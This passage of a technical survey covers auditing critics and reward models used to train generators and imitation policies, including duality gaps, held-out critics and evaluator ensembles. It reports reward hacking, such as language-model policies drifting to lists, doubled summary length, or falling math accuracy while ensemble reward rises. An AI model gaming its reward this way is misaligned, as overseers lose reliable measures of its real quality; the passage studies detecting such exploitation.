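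The alternative is a warm start, where the auditor continues training from the training critic's weights. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) do this to save time in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. As long as the optimiser works, the new critic also ends up no worse than the old one on the data it trains on. But it starts with the old critic's features, so it may keep missing any differences that those features ignore. A warm-started critic can therefore provide evidence of slack, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that there is none. Since the bound holds for every critic, an auditor can train both kinds and use the early-stopping part of the data to choose between them.

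Stopping a fresh critic's training too soon also hides slack. Grnarova and colleagues evaluated five generators after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 optimisation steps, using a measure that contains a retrained critic. The ranking never changed, and they conclude that a fixed number of steps is good enough for comparing models. But the values for the two worst generators rose by about a quarter, from 10.02 to 12.3 and from 10.84 to 13.7. A fixed number of steps may be enough for a ranking, but estimating the amount of slack requires critics that have stopped improving.

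### The duality gap

The measure in that experiment was the duality gap, which adds a worst-case test of the critic to the retraining of a new one. Write M(π, D) for the objective ½E_P[ln D] + ½E_Q[ln(1 − D)], where Q is the distribution that policy π produces. Then

DG(π, D) = max over D′ of M(π, D′) − min over π′ of M(π′, D).

The maximum calls for a fresh critic against the current policy, and the minimum for a new policy against the current critic. Adding and subtracting M(π, D) splits the duality gap into two non-negative parts:

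DG = [the critic's slack on the current policy] + [M(π, D) − min over π′ of M(π′, D)].

The second bracket is the amount by which another policy could lower the estimate while the critic stays fixed. In the three-outcome example, the critic has no slack at the start, but a policy that always produced outcome 3 would lower the estimate from 0.102 to −0.761, so the duality gap is already 0.863. It rises to 1.184 after the move to Q₁. The duality gap can therefore be used to detect an exploitable critic before any policy has exploited it, which the fresh-critic test alone cannot do. A high value is not evidence that a policy has already exploited the critic.

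Grnarova and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at least as large as the JS divergence. The maximum equals JS − ln 2. The minimum is at most −ln 2, because π′ could reproduce the expert exactly, and no critic can score above −ln 2 when the two distributions are identical. The difference is therefore at least JS. The proof assumes that some available policy can match the expert, which may not be true when a robot imitates a human. If each search gets within ε of its optimum, the measured gap is only guaranteed to be at least JS − 2ε. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that computing the exact gap is NP-hard, since both searches run over non-convex functions.

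On toy data with 8, 20 and 25 clusters, generators that covered every cluster ended with duality gaps of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.03. Unstable generators, which covered only one to three clusters, ended with gaps of 13, 1.22 and 12.09. The fresh-critic half of the gap tracked the generator's quality more closely than the full gap, which also depends on the state of the training critic. In stable runs, the correlation with the number of clusters covered was between −0.93 and −0.97 for the fresh-critic half and between −0.59 and −0.71 for the full gap. The fresh-critic half was also faster to compute, taking 7 seconds against 27 in a comparison on CIFAR10. For an agent the difference is much greater, because finding the worst-case policy takes a complete reinforcement-learning run against a frozen critic. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) mentions a later extension, the proximal duality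 gap, for GAN training in general.

### Wasserstein estimates beside exact densities

A Wasserstein critic estimates K·W₁, where K is its Lipschitz constant, the limit on its steepness. The slack inequality holds for K·W₁ if the training critic and the fresh critic have the same limit K. Otherwise, the gap between their estimates may reflect only a difference in scale. Weight clipping makes it easy to change K by accident. In a five-layer critic with ReLU activations and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2⁵, so moving the clipping limit from 0.01 to 0.02 can raise the estimate 32-fold with no change in the policy. A gradient penalty, which Im and colleagues used for their Wasserstein critics, discourages steepness without capping it, so its strength also needs to stay fixed.

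Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, handled the problem by giving their independent critic the same architecture and the same weight clipping in every experiment, which keeps K roughly constant. The purpose of the study was to check GAN training against exact probabilities, which most generators can't supply. A Real NVP can, because it turns random noise z into an image x through a chain of invertible transformations. Its log-density is

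ln q(x) = ln n(z) − ln|det ∂x/∂z|,

where n is the standard normal density and the determinant measures how much the chain stretches volume around z.

Danihelka and colleagues built versions with 7, 13 and 19 transformations. They trained each architecture both by maximum likelihood, which directly raises the density of the training images, and as a Wasserstein GAN, using MNIST digits and 32 × 32 celebrity face photographs. They measured negative log-density in bits per dimension, where lower is better and a model that spreads its probability uniformly over all images scores 8. The 19-transformation model trained by likelihood scored 4.27 on validation faces. Under Wasserstein training, the figure rose as training went on and ended above the uniform model's 8. All 19,867 validation faces had low densities, so a few outliers did not cause the poor result. Yet the GAN's faces looked more coherent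 than those of the likelihood-trained model.

Running the transformations backwards gave a second check that needed no critic. If a generator matches the data, real images should map back to noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the first two noise variables, the standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 with the likelihood-trained model, and 3.95 and 8.96 with the GAN-trained one. The GAN had concentrated its probability in a region of almost no volume, where pixels are too strongly correlated. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that recognising this may require a more powerful critic. Training a GAN on the JS objective led to the same problem.

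The independent critic learned to separate validation images from generated ones, and the generator never received its gradients. In at least one experiment it trained alongside the generator, which makes it a held-out critic rather than a fresh one. It ranked the likelihood-trained models correctly, placing the one with 19 transformations closest to the data. It gave the Wasserstein-trained models with 7 and 19 transformations about the same distance. Those two models had trained against the same critic architecture, and the paper reports that the choice of training critic strongly influenced a generator's performance.

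The two measurements concern different divergences, so these results don't prove that anything fooled the independent critic. The average negative log-density equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data‖generator), and the entropy is the same for every model. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a score above 8 instead of 4.27 means KL is larger by more than 11,000 bits per image. W₁ can still be small, as it is for the two parallel segments a short distance apart. The Wasserstein GAN may well have reduced the distance it trained on while KL became enormous. A fresh Wasserstein critic would not have helped anyone who needed a bound on KL.

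Classifiers also have trouble with such large values. In an appendix, Danihelka and colleagues used a Real NVP in a setting where they could estimate a KL divergence without bias, and found that a discriminator trained on samples underestimated the divergence when it was large. They propose splitting a large KL into a sum of smaller ones, one per variable, each easier to learn. In an audit, fresh critics may therefore be least accurate early in a run, when policy and expert are furthest apart, which would shrink the early gap and exaggerate its growth.

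### Re-estimating with the same reward models

Running an estimator again after training does not retrain it. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that removes noise step by step, on four rewards at once. For each reward, they define a "positive policy" by multiplying the current generator's probability of each image by that image's reward, then rescaling. They measure how far the generator is from this policy with the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), and use the result to decide at which denoising steps each reward should count most. They can't sample from the positive policies, so they substitute images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5.

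After training, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on the final checkpoint. The total over the four rewards had dropped from 3.241 to 0.113. The largest part, for a reward that checks whether text in the image is legible and correct, had dropped from 2.278 to 0.028. They conclude that training closed almost all of the gap. But the second measurement used the same reward models, reference images and formula as the first, and no newly trained critic.

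The formula shows how little that can establish. It adds up differences between successive denoising steps, and all the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from the clipping of negative differences, what remains for each prompt is

ln(mean reward of the reference images) − ln(mean reward of the generator's own images).

The reference images don't change, so the estimate falls whenever the generator earns more reward, which is what it trained to do. The estimate would fall in the same way if the generator had learned to produce ugly images that the text reader scores highly. An exact calculation would have the same problem, because the positive policy is defined relative to the generator being tested. If every image earned the same reward, the two distributions would be identical and the divergence would be zero, whatever the images looked like.

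Chen and colleagues replaced the reference images with another generator's and obtained similar curves, but only for the untrained model. Their better evidence comes from four judges not used in training. In the text-rendering experiment, the trained generator scored higher than the original on all four. In a second experiment, which rewarded correct object counts, colours and positions, that reward rose from 0.244 to 0.874 while the average score from one of the judges, HPSv3, fell from 9.19 to 8.58. The judges rate image quality and don't estimate the divergence. Auditing the divergence would mean training new classifiers to separate the final generator's images from the reference images, and doing the same for the original generator.

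## What a fresh critic can miss

A fresh critic's estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, so a high estimate is strong evidence that the policy is far from the expert, but a low one is only weak evidence that it is close. Four results describe ways critics fail that longer training does not fix.

### A ceiling on guaranteed estimates

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on KL divergence from a modest number of samples. If a method computes a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from N samples of Q, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q, then the bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. This is true even if the method has complete knowledge of P.

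The proof mixes a trace of P into Q:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.

Q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the density ratio P/Q̃ never exceeds N and KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws from Q̃ include none from the P component, and then they have the same distribution as N draws from Q. A method that often returned more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore overstate the divergence too often on samples from Q̃.

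The ceiling is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 13.8 nats for 1,000,000. For mutual information estimated from N pairs at 99% confidence, McAllester and Stratos prove a looser ceiling of 2 ln N + 5, or 18.8 and 32.6 nats at these sample sizes. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the KL result for n samples from each distribution, which is what an auditor usually has.

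The ceiling depends on the number of samples from the second distribution. For KL(expert‖policy), a simulator can supply a million policy trajectories. For KL(policy‖expert), the auditor has only the expert demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, no guaranteed bound on the trajectory divergence can exceed 2.3 nats. A policy that differs from the expert by an average of 0.1 nats per step reaches that divergence after 23 steps.

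An estimate above ln N can be right, but the samples alone can't guarantee it. McAllester and Stratos suggest writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and fitting a probability model to estimate each. On pairs of related news articles, this gave an estimate of 120 bits, or 83 nats. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so an auditor can't use it to prove slack. JS and total variation avoid the ceiling because JS never exceeds ln 2 and total variation never exceeds 1.

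### Variance that grows exponentially

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, analysed the average of e^T over samples from Q, a term that the common KL bounds contain. Suppose the critic is perfect, so that e^T equals the density ratio r = p/q. The mean of r under Q is 1, and its variance is

Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln r]) − 1 = e^KL(P‖Q) − 1.

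The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. Averaging over n samples divides the variance by n, so with 1,000 samples the standard deviation of the average is at least 0.08 when the true KL is 2 nats, 0.38 at 5 nats and 4.7 at 10 nats. The Donsker–Varadhan bound takes the logarithm of this average, and its variance follows the same law once n is large.

Rare samples with enormous ratios produce most of this variance. A typical test set contains none of them, so the average comes out too low, the KL estimate too high and the standard error too small. A high KL estimate from a fresh critic is therefore weaker evidence than a high JS estimate. With JS, the auditor can clip the critic's outputs to between 0.01 and 0.99, which still gives a valid lower bound and prevents any one sample from dominating the estimate.

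Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips e^T inside the average. On Gaussian test problems, its variance was up to 100 times smaller than an unclipped bound's. But clipping the largest values can push the estimate above the true KL, so SMILE doesn't give a lower bound.

They also proposed three self-consistency tests that an auditor can run without knowing the true value. In their experiments, X was an image and Y was its top rows.

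- Independence: if X and Y are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- Data processing: a second copy of X and a more severely cropped copy of Y add no information, so including them should not change the estimate.
- Additivity: two independent images and their crops should give twice the estimate for one.

Song and Ermon tested three critic-based estimators on MNIST and CIFAR10: MINE, SMILE and a contrastive method that trains the critic to match each X with its own Y within a batch. All three passed the independence test, and only MINE had trouble with the data-processing test, on MNIST. All three failed the additivity test unless Y contained very few rows. With more rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one. A fourth method, which fitted probability models instead of a critic, was nearly perfect on additivity but failed the independence test and did poorly on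 the data-processing test with CIFAR10.

The additivity failure suggests that a critic could give about the same divergence estimate for a policy with two unrelated faults as for a policy with one. To check for this, the auditor can group independent trajectories into pairs and train fresh critics on them. The KL between the distributions of pairs is exactly twice the KL between the distributions of single trajectories, so the estimate should also double. The auditor can also adapt the independence test by splitting the policy's own trajectories into two groups and estimating the divergence between them, which should be about zero.

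More recent estimators reduce the variance problem only under certain conditions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that neural estimates can succeed if the data have a simple low-dimensional structure, the critic is expressive enough to capture it and there are enough samples. The paper checks for bias by repeating the estimate on subsamples, and it introduces a family of critics with less bias and variance when mutual information is high. Because the method assumes this structure, the ln N theorem doesn't apply to it, as the theorem covers only methods that must work for every distribution. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network to predict mutual information, reports that the network roughly passes the independence test but fails the other two.

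### Critics too small to notice missing variety

A policy may reproduce only a small part of an expert's range without its critic detecting the difference. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that once a finite set of samples from a distribution reaches size p/ε², up to constants and a logarithmic factor, no critic with p parameters can detect a difference larger than ε between the samples and the full distribution.

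The argument works by counting critics. For one fixed critic, the average output over m samples is close to the average over the whole distribution, and the chance that the two differ by more than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². There are infinitely many critics with p parameters, but they fall into a finite number of groups whose members give nearly the same outputs, and the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to p. With enough samples, the chance of such a difference in any group is still tiny. Training the critic on more data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

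A policy that replays a large enough store of expert behaviour could therefore look perfect to every critic of a given size. Even so, if the expert's distribution is continuous, the true JS divergence is ln 2, its maximum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which presents the same theory in textbook form, interprets a small distance of this kind to mean only that no critic in the class does much better than guessing.

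For a critic with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, however, p/ε² is 100 million, and the theorem doesn't cover smaller stores. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for the problem in practice using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. More generally, s draws from N equally likely outcomes contain a repeat with probability about 1 − exp(−s²/(2N)), so repeats become likely once s is near √N. In the test, s images are drawn from a generator, a program flags the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks those pairs for duplicates. If about half of such samples contain duplicates, the generator probably produces only about s² distinct images.

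Arora and Zhang found duplicates in at least half of the 400-image samples from two GANs trained on celebrity faces. That implies each GAN could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 images in the training set. The duplicates looked different from the nearest training images, so the generators lacked variety but had not simply memorised the data. A third GAN needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often. Arora and Zhang also varied the discriminator's size and found that diversity grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off, although they call this a crude first test. The result fits Gulrajani and colleagues' finding that replayed images beat a smaller critic more easily.

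An auditor can search a policy's trajectories for near-duplicates in the same way, using the expert's own trajectories as the baseline. The baseline is needed because a good expert on a narrow task also repeats itself. One very common outcome can mislead the test. If a policy does the same thing 10% of the time, a sample of 20 trajectories will often contain a repeat, even if the rest of its behaviour is varied.

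### Distributions that barely overlap

A critic can separate two distributions almost perfectly and still misjudge how far apart they are. Suppose the true log density ratio is 30 on typical expert samples and the critic outputs 10. Its classification loss on those samples is ln(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.000045, so further training can barely reduce it. But averaging the critic's log ratio over these samples gives a KL estimate that is 20 nats too low.

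Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and report that it typically appears when KL exceeds about 20 nats. The discriminator in Danihelka and colleagues' appendix also underestimated large values. Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two bell curves centred on the same point, with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. Their critic had the correct form and only one parameter, fitted by grid search, but with 10,000 samples the fitted ratio was still far off, so a finite sample is enough to cause the problem. The KL in this example is only 13.3 nats, so a KL below 20 nats doesn't rule the problem out.

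Their remedy, telescoping, replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. Let p₀ be the first distribution, p_m the second and the rest a chain of intermediate distributions. Then

ln(p₀/p_m) = ln(p₀/p₁) + ln(p₁/p₂) + … + ln(p_(m−1)/p_m).

1. Pair random samples from the two distributions and blend each pair in gradually changing proportions. For discrete data, swap some components of one sample for the other's. Each stage of blending gives one intermediate dataset.
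2. Train a classifier to separate each dataset from the next. The classifiers share most of their network.
3. Add up their log density ratios at the point of interest.

Neighbouring datasets overlap, so errors in the ratio still raise the loss noticeably. In the bell-curve example, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000.

One weakness is that step 3 evaluates every classifier at the same point, although a classifier at the far end of the chain never trained on samples from the near end. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments but wanted further analysis, and *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) raises the same concern. Telescoping also doesn't remove the ln N ceiling. Putting the summed log ratio into the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives a valid lower bound, but one with the exponential variance. Averaging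 the log ratio over samples from P avoids that variance but doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

Several newer methods ease the overlap problem further by using a continuous path between the distributions. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports better accuracy on distant Gaussians than an earlier path method, and training steps that take less than half the time. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces a slow numerical integration along the path with a single step. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) replaces the fixed blends with a diffusion bridge, which covers more of the space between the two distributions.

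These methods still depend on some overlap between the two distributions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) warns that a ratio fitted outside the region where both distributions have data is extrapolation, and that a critic's score needs a separate calibration check before anyone treats it as a ratio. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests plotting a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each set of samples as a quick diagnostic. If the two histograms don't overlap, the distributions probably share little support, and the auditor should conclude that they are far apart without relying on the exact figure.

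Another option is to estimate something easier. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares P with the equal mixture of P and Q, as JS does, so the ratio can't exceed 2. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* aims for a single number, the average of ln(p₀/p₁) over samples from a third distribution. If the third distribution is the expert's, p₀ the final policy's and p₁ an early policy's, this average equals

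KL(expert‖early policy) − KL(expert‖final policy),

which is the true fall in divergence that an audit tries to measure. The paper also shows fundamental limits on estimating this number.

### What test accuracy can guarantee

Total variation has a lower bound that needs no density ratio. Suppose a classifier labels every outcome in some region R as the expert's and everything else as the policy's. On a test with equal numbers from each, its expected accuracy is

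A = ½P(R) + ½[1 − Q(R)] = ½ + ½[P(R) − Q(R)] ≤ ½ + ½TV(P, Q),

so TV(P, Q) ≥ 2A − 1. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same bound by comparing the classifier with the best possible one. If the classes are unequal, the auditor can add the accuracies on the two classes and subtract 1, as *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) does. The bound holds for every pair of distributions and every classifier chosen without using the test data. Because each test sample counts only as right or wrong, rare samples can't dominate the average.

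Suppose a fresh critic labels 80% of 2,000 independent test samples correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000) = 0.0089, so the lower end of a 95% interval for A is 0.80 − 1.96 × 0.0089 = 0.7825. Total variation is therefore at least about 0.565. The Wilson interval, a more careful approximation used in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), lowers this bound only to 0.564.

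If the 2,000 samples were steps from only 40 trajectories, they would not be independent, and the auditor should classify whole trajectories instead. With the Wilson interval, 80% accuracy on 40 trajectories gives a lower bound on total variation of only about 0.30.

The result also gives a lower bound on JS. The total variation between P and the equal mixture is half of TV(P, Q), and by Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least twice the square of total variation. Applying this to both halves of the JS formula gives JS ≥ ½TV². A total variation of 0.565 therefore means a JS of at least 0.16 nats, so a training critic's estimate of 0.05 would be at least 0.11 too low.

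This interval covers only the uncertainty from the test set. Retraining the critic from another initialisation may give a different accuracy, so *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* reports the spread over repeated training runs separately.

An accuracy near 50% is hard to interpret. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that if a critic's accuracy is A, the true total variation exceeds 2A − 1 by twice the critic's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. If a critic is right 52% of the time and no classifier could do better, total variation is 0.04. If the best classifier would instead be right 80% of the time, total variation is 0.60. An auditor can't tell which case applies from the critic's accuracy alone.

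## Scoring the policy with critics it was never trained against

A held-out critic, whose output never enters the policy's reward, can give a result sooner than a fresh one. If the policy improves its score by exploiting a fault that only the training critic has, the gap between the two critics' estimates will grow.

### Where held-out critics come from

A side critic trains alongside the run. In each round it receives the same samples as the training critic, but it starts from a different initialisation and the policy update doesn't use its output. Because it keeps training on the current policy's samples, it estimates that policy's divergence from the expert. However, it may learn the same errors as the training critic from the same data, so giving it separate expert demonstrations helps.

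Bai and colleagues did something similar with reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. According to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), they trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored it with another that had been trained on different preference data. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between the two as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understates the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

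Critics from runs with other random seeds are more independent, but they trained against other policies. Within the policy's own run, a critic saved after the policy checkpoint under test is held out, because that policy never trained on its output. A critic saved earlier isn't held out, but it can show whether the policy has returned to an old fault.

### The policy-by-critic table

With several runs, the auditor can score every policy with every critic. Each entry is the JS lower bound computed with one critic on test samples from the expert and one policy. Lower values mean the policy looks closer to the expert. The numbers below are invented.

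| | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Side critic from the policy's own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Policy B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Policy C | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each row of the table shows the values that different critics give for one policy. Policies B and C look normal. Their own training critics give higher values than the critics from other runs, as we would expect, because a critic trained against a different policy usually gives a looser bound. Policy A shows the pattern of exploitation, since its own critic gives a much lower value than any other. Apart from sampling error, every entry in a row is a lower bound on the same divergence, so critic A has slack of at least 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.22 on policy A. Without the side critic, the value from critic C would still have shown that critic A's slack was at least 0.17. As with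 fresh critics, the auditor needs the same table from early in the run to tell how much of the slack is new.

Comparing policies down a single critic's column can mislead. Critic A gives policy C the best score of the three, but that score is negative and policy C's true divergence is at least 0.20. Low values from critics B and C would also not have ruled out that policy A had fooled its critic, because their bounds might have been loose.

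### Why another policy's critic may not measure a divergence

A critic that reaches its optimum against policy B outputs D = p/(p + q_B), where p is the expert's probability and q_B is B's. Its log ratio, ln[(1 − D)/D], is then ln(q_B/p). The average of this over B's own samples is KL(B‖expert). Over samples from another policy A, the average is

E_A[ln(q_B/p)] = KL(A‖expert) − KL(A‖B).

Averaging a critic trained against policy B over policy A's samples measures whether A is closer to the expert than to B. Suppose the expert chooses each of two actions half the time, B chooses the first 90% of the time and A chooses it 10% of the time. A's true KL from the expert is 0.37 nats and its KL from B is 1.76, so the critic's average is 0.37 − 1.76 = −1.39. Averaging ln(p/q_B) over the expert's samples is even less useful, because it always gives KL(expert‖B), whichever policy the auditor meant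 to test.

A Wasserstein critic can misjudge even samples from the policy it was trained against. An optimal critic has to satisfy f(x) − f(y) = |x − y| only when an optimal transport plan matches expert sample x with policy sample y. Suppose the expert's samples lie at 2, 2 and 5 on a line and the policy's at 1, 6 and 7. If we set the optimal critic to 0 at 1, it must equal 1 at 2, −2 at 5, −3 at 6 and −4 at 7. The difference in averages is 7/3, which equals W₁, yet the policy's sample at 1 scores higher than the expert's at 5. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017) give a similar example in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* and warn that a generator could learn to produce samples in the wrong place. They add that this doesn't seem to cause major problems in ordinary training, where later critic updates may correct it.

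A critic's highest values can also lie where neither distribution has any samples. If the expert always produces 1 and the policy always produces 0, f(x) = x is an optimal critic and gives the correct distance of 1. But if the policy moved to 5, the same critic would estimate the distance as 1 − 5 = −4, when the true distance would be 4. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu, 2022) illustrates the same problem with an optimal critic whose highest values lie away from the real data.

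They also saw it in practice with a pretrained generator of celebrity faces. Tiny changes to the generator's input could move the critic's output across much of its range with no significant visible change in the image. When they trained only the critic for longer, the problem of unrealistic images getting high scores grew worse, and the critic came to give higher scores to very bright pictures. The critic behaved better when they kept training the generator too, at a fifth of the critic's learning rate. So a Wasserstein critic trained for longer on a frozen policy may give a better estimate for that policy and still score other samples poorly.

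There are two sound ways to use a critic from another run:

- Refit it on the audited policy's samples, with the usual early stopping and separate test data. It then estimates the right divergence. It also starts with features from a different run, so it is less likely than a warm-started training critic to miss the same differences.
- Leave it unchanged and use its scores only to compare similar policies, without treating them as distances. The one exception is the row test above, which is valid for any critic.

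### Swapping discriminators between two runs

Im had proposed a comparison based on unchanged discriminators two years before his study of GAN objectives. Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, had two generators swap discriminators. If G₁ trained with D₁ and G₂ with D₂, the contest uses two ratios:

r_sample = (error rate of D₁ on G₂'s images) / (error rate of D₂ on G₁'s images)

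r_test = (error rate of D₁ on real test images) / (error rate of D₂ on real test images).

If r_test is close to 1, G₁ wins when r_sample is below 1 and G₂ wins when it is above 1. Otherwise the result is a tie. Without the condition on r_test, a discriminator that called every image fake would make no errors on the other generator's images, and its own generator would always win.

These contests were between versions of a generator that built up an image in one, three or five steps, and the version with more steps always won. On LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, the five-step version beat the one-step version with an r_sample of 13.97 and an r_test of 0.99. On CIFAR10, the one-step version lost twice, but the r_sample values were only 1.001 and 1.011, and the r_test values were 1.28 and 1.29. One MNIST win had an r_test of 0.79. The paper doesn't define "close to 1", but these last three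 results look more like ties than wins.

Im and colleagues also tested their discriminators on digits from two models that had not trained against any discriminator. The three-step version's discriminator misclassified 1% of one model's images and 10.6% of the other's, which suggests that a discriminator can work on unfamiliar samples. An auditor would also compare each policy's score under the swapped critic with its score under its own critic, since the contest only shows which of two generators did better.

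### Tournaments between checkpoints

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to a tournament. In each match, one discriminator classifies a batch of real images and a batch from one generator. Every mistake counts as a win for the generator, so a win rate of 0.5 means the discriminator did no better than chance. They summarised the results as an average win rate and as a skill rating from Glicko2, a rating system for games such as chess. Glicko2 gives a generator more credit for beating a strong discriminator.

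"Skill Rating for Generative Models" saved 20 checkpoints of the generator and the discriminator from one run on photographs of house numbers, and played every generator against every discriminator. The average win rate and the skill rating both tracked progress about as well as a standard score based on an image classifier. Without the matches between distant checkpoints, the skill rating still worked but the average win rate did not. Those matches included early generators against late discriminators, which were among the most informative.

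A larger tournament used discriminators from three different GANs and generators from six models. The discriminators ranked the generators plausibly, even those they had never trained against. But they rated real images only slightly above the best generated ones, so the gaps between their scores were unreliable. They also rated real images covered with black rectangles only slightly below images that had merely been lightened. Olsson and colleagues point out that nothing forces a discriminator to call an unfamiliar image fake, which is the weakness the policy exploited in the three-outcome example.

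A late discriminator can also get worse at recognising early mistakes. In a test with a simple bell-curve distribution, the generator had learned the distribution by iteration 8,000, and discriminators from then on no longer gave useful scores. Discriminators that had trained against ten past generators could still score early samples. A critic in imitation learning could likewise lose the ability to recognise early faults, and it would then give a misleading score to a policy that returned to them. A generator can also do well in a tournament of single samples by repeating a few convincing images. Critics that receive groups of trajectories would be better able to detect a policy that repeats itself in this way.

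### What ensembles can and can't reveal

An ensemble combines several critics' outputs, often by averaging them. If the average is the reward, none of those critics is held out. Designers hope that several critics will be harder to exploit at once than one, and that disagreement between them will show when a policy is exploiting them.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested both hopes with reward models, which estimate human preference rather than divergence. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one model picked the best of several answers, it scored its picks higher than the other models did, and models with different pretraining scored them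 much lower than models that shared its pretraining. The models' rankings of the policy's answers also agreed less as reinforcement learning went on.

Ensembles reduced the problem, especially when their members had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's answers 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But every member rewarded some of the same faults. About 8% of the answers in one set of human preference data were lists, but training with the ensemble raised the policy's share to roughly 50%. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

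An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models found less reward hacking than a language model that had never seen those data. A held-out critic may likewise be too lenient if it shares the training critic's data.

More varied ensembles have not solved this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average score from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

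Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why agreement is such weak evidence. Suppose each of J evaluators makes an error c + u, where c is shared and u is its own independent error. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] Var(u).

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. With four evaluators and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.75 whether Var(c) is 0 or 10, but the variance of the average's error is 0.25 in the first case and 10.25 in the second. We can't recover c from any other statistic computed from the scores either, because adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged.

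In one test, four evaluators reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. In a second, an ensemble of five overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.107 less than a single evaluator did, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. The second test used 120 mathematics problems and a small generator that got only 3% of its answers right, so its results may not generalise.

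A held-out evaluator provides evidence from outside the ensemble, but its own errors can look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. Two held-out evaluators with independent errors would avoid this problem, though independence is hard to establish. When Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families, the correlation between the evaluators' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

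Divergence critics have an advantage here, because the auditor knows which samples came from the expert. A new critic with different features can therefore reveal an error that the whole ensemble shares, by separating the labelled test samples better than any member does.

### Cost and warnings during a run

A side critic adds one more network to update in each round but needs no extra episodes. A table of ten policies and ten critics needs ten sets of trajectories and a hundred scoring passes, with no new training. Fresh critics take more computation but usually give tighter bounds. Ensembles can save computation by sharing most of one network and giving each member its own output layer, a design that *UMM-RM* (2025) describes for reward models. Because the members then share features, they are more likely to make the same errors.

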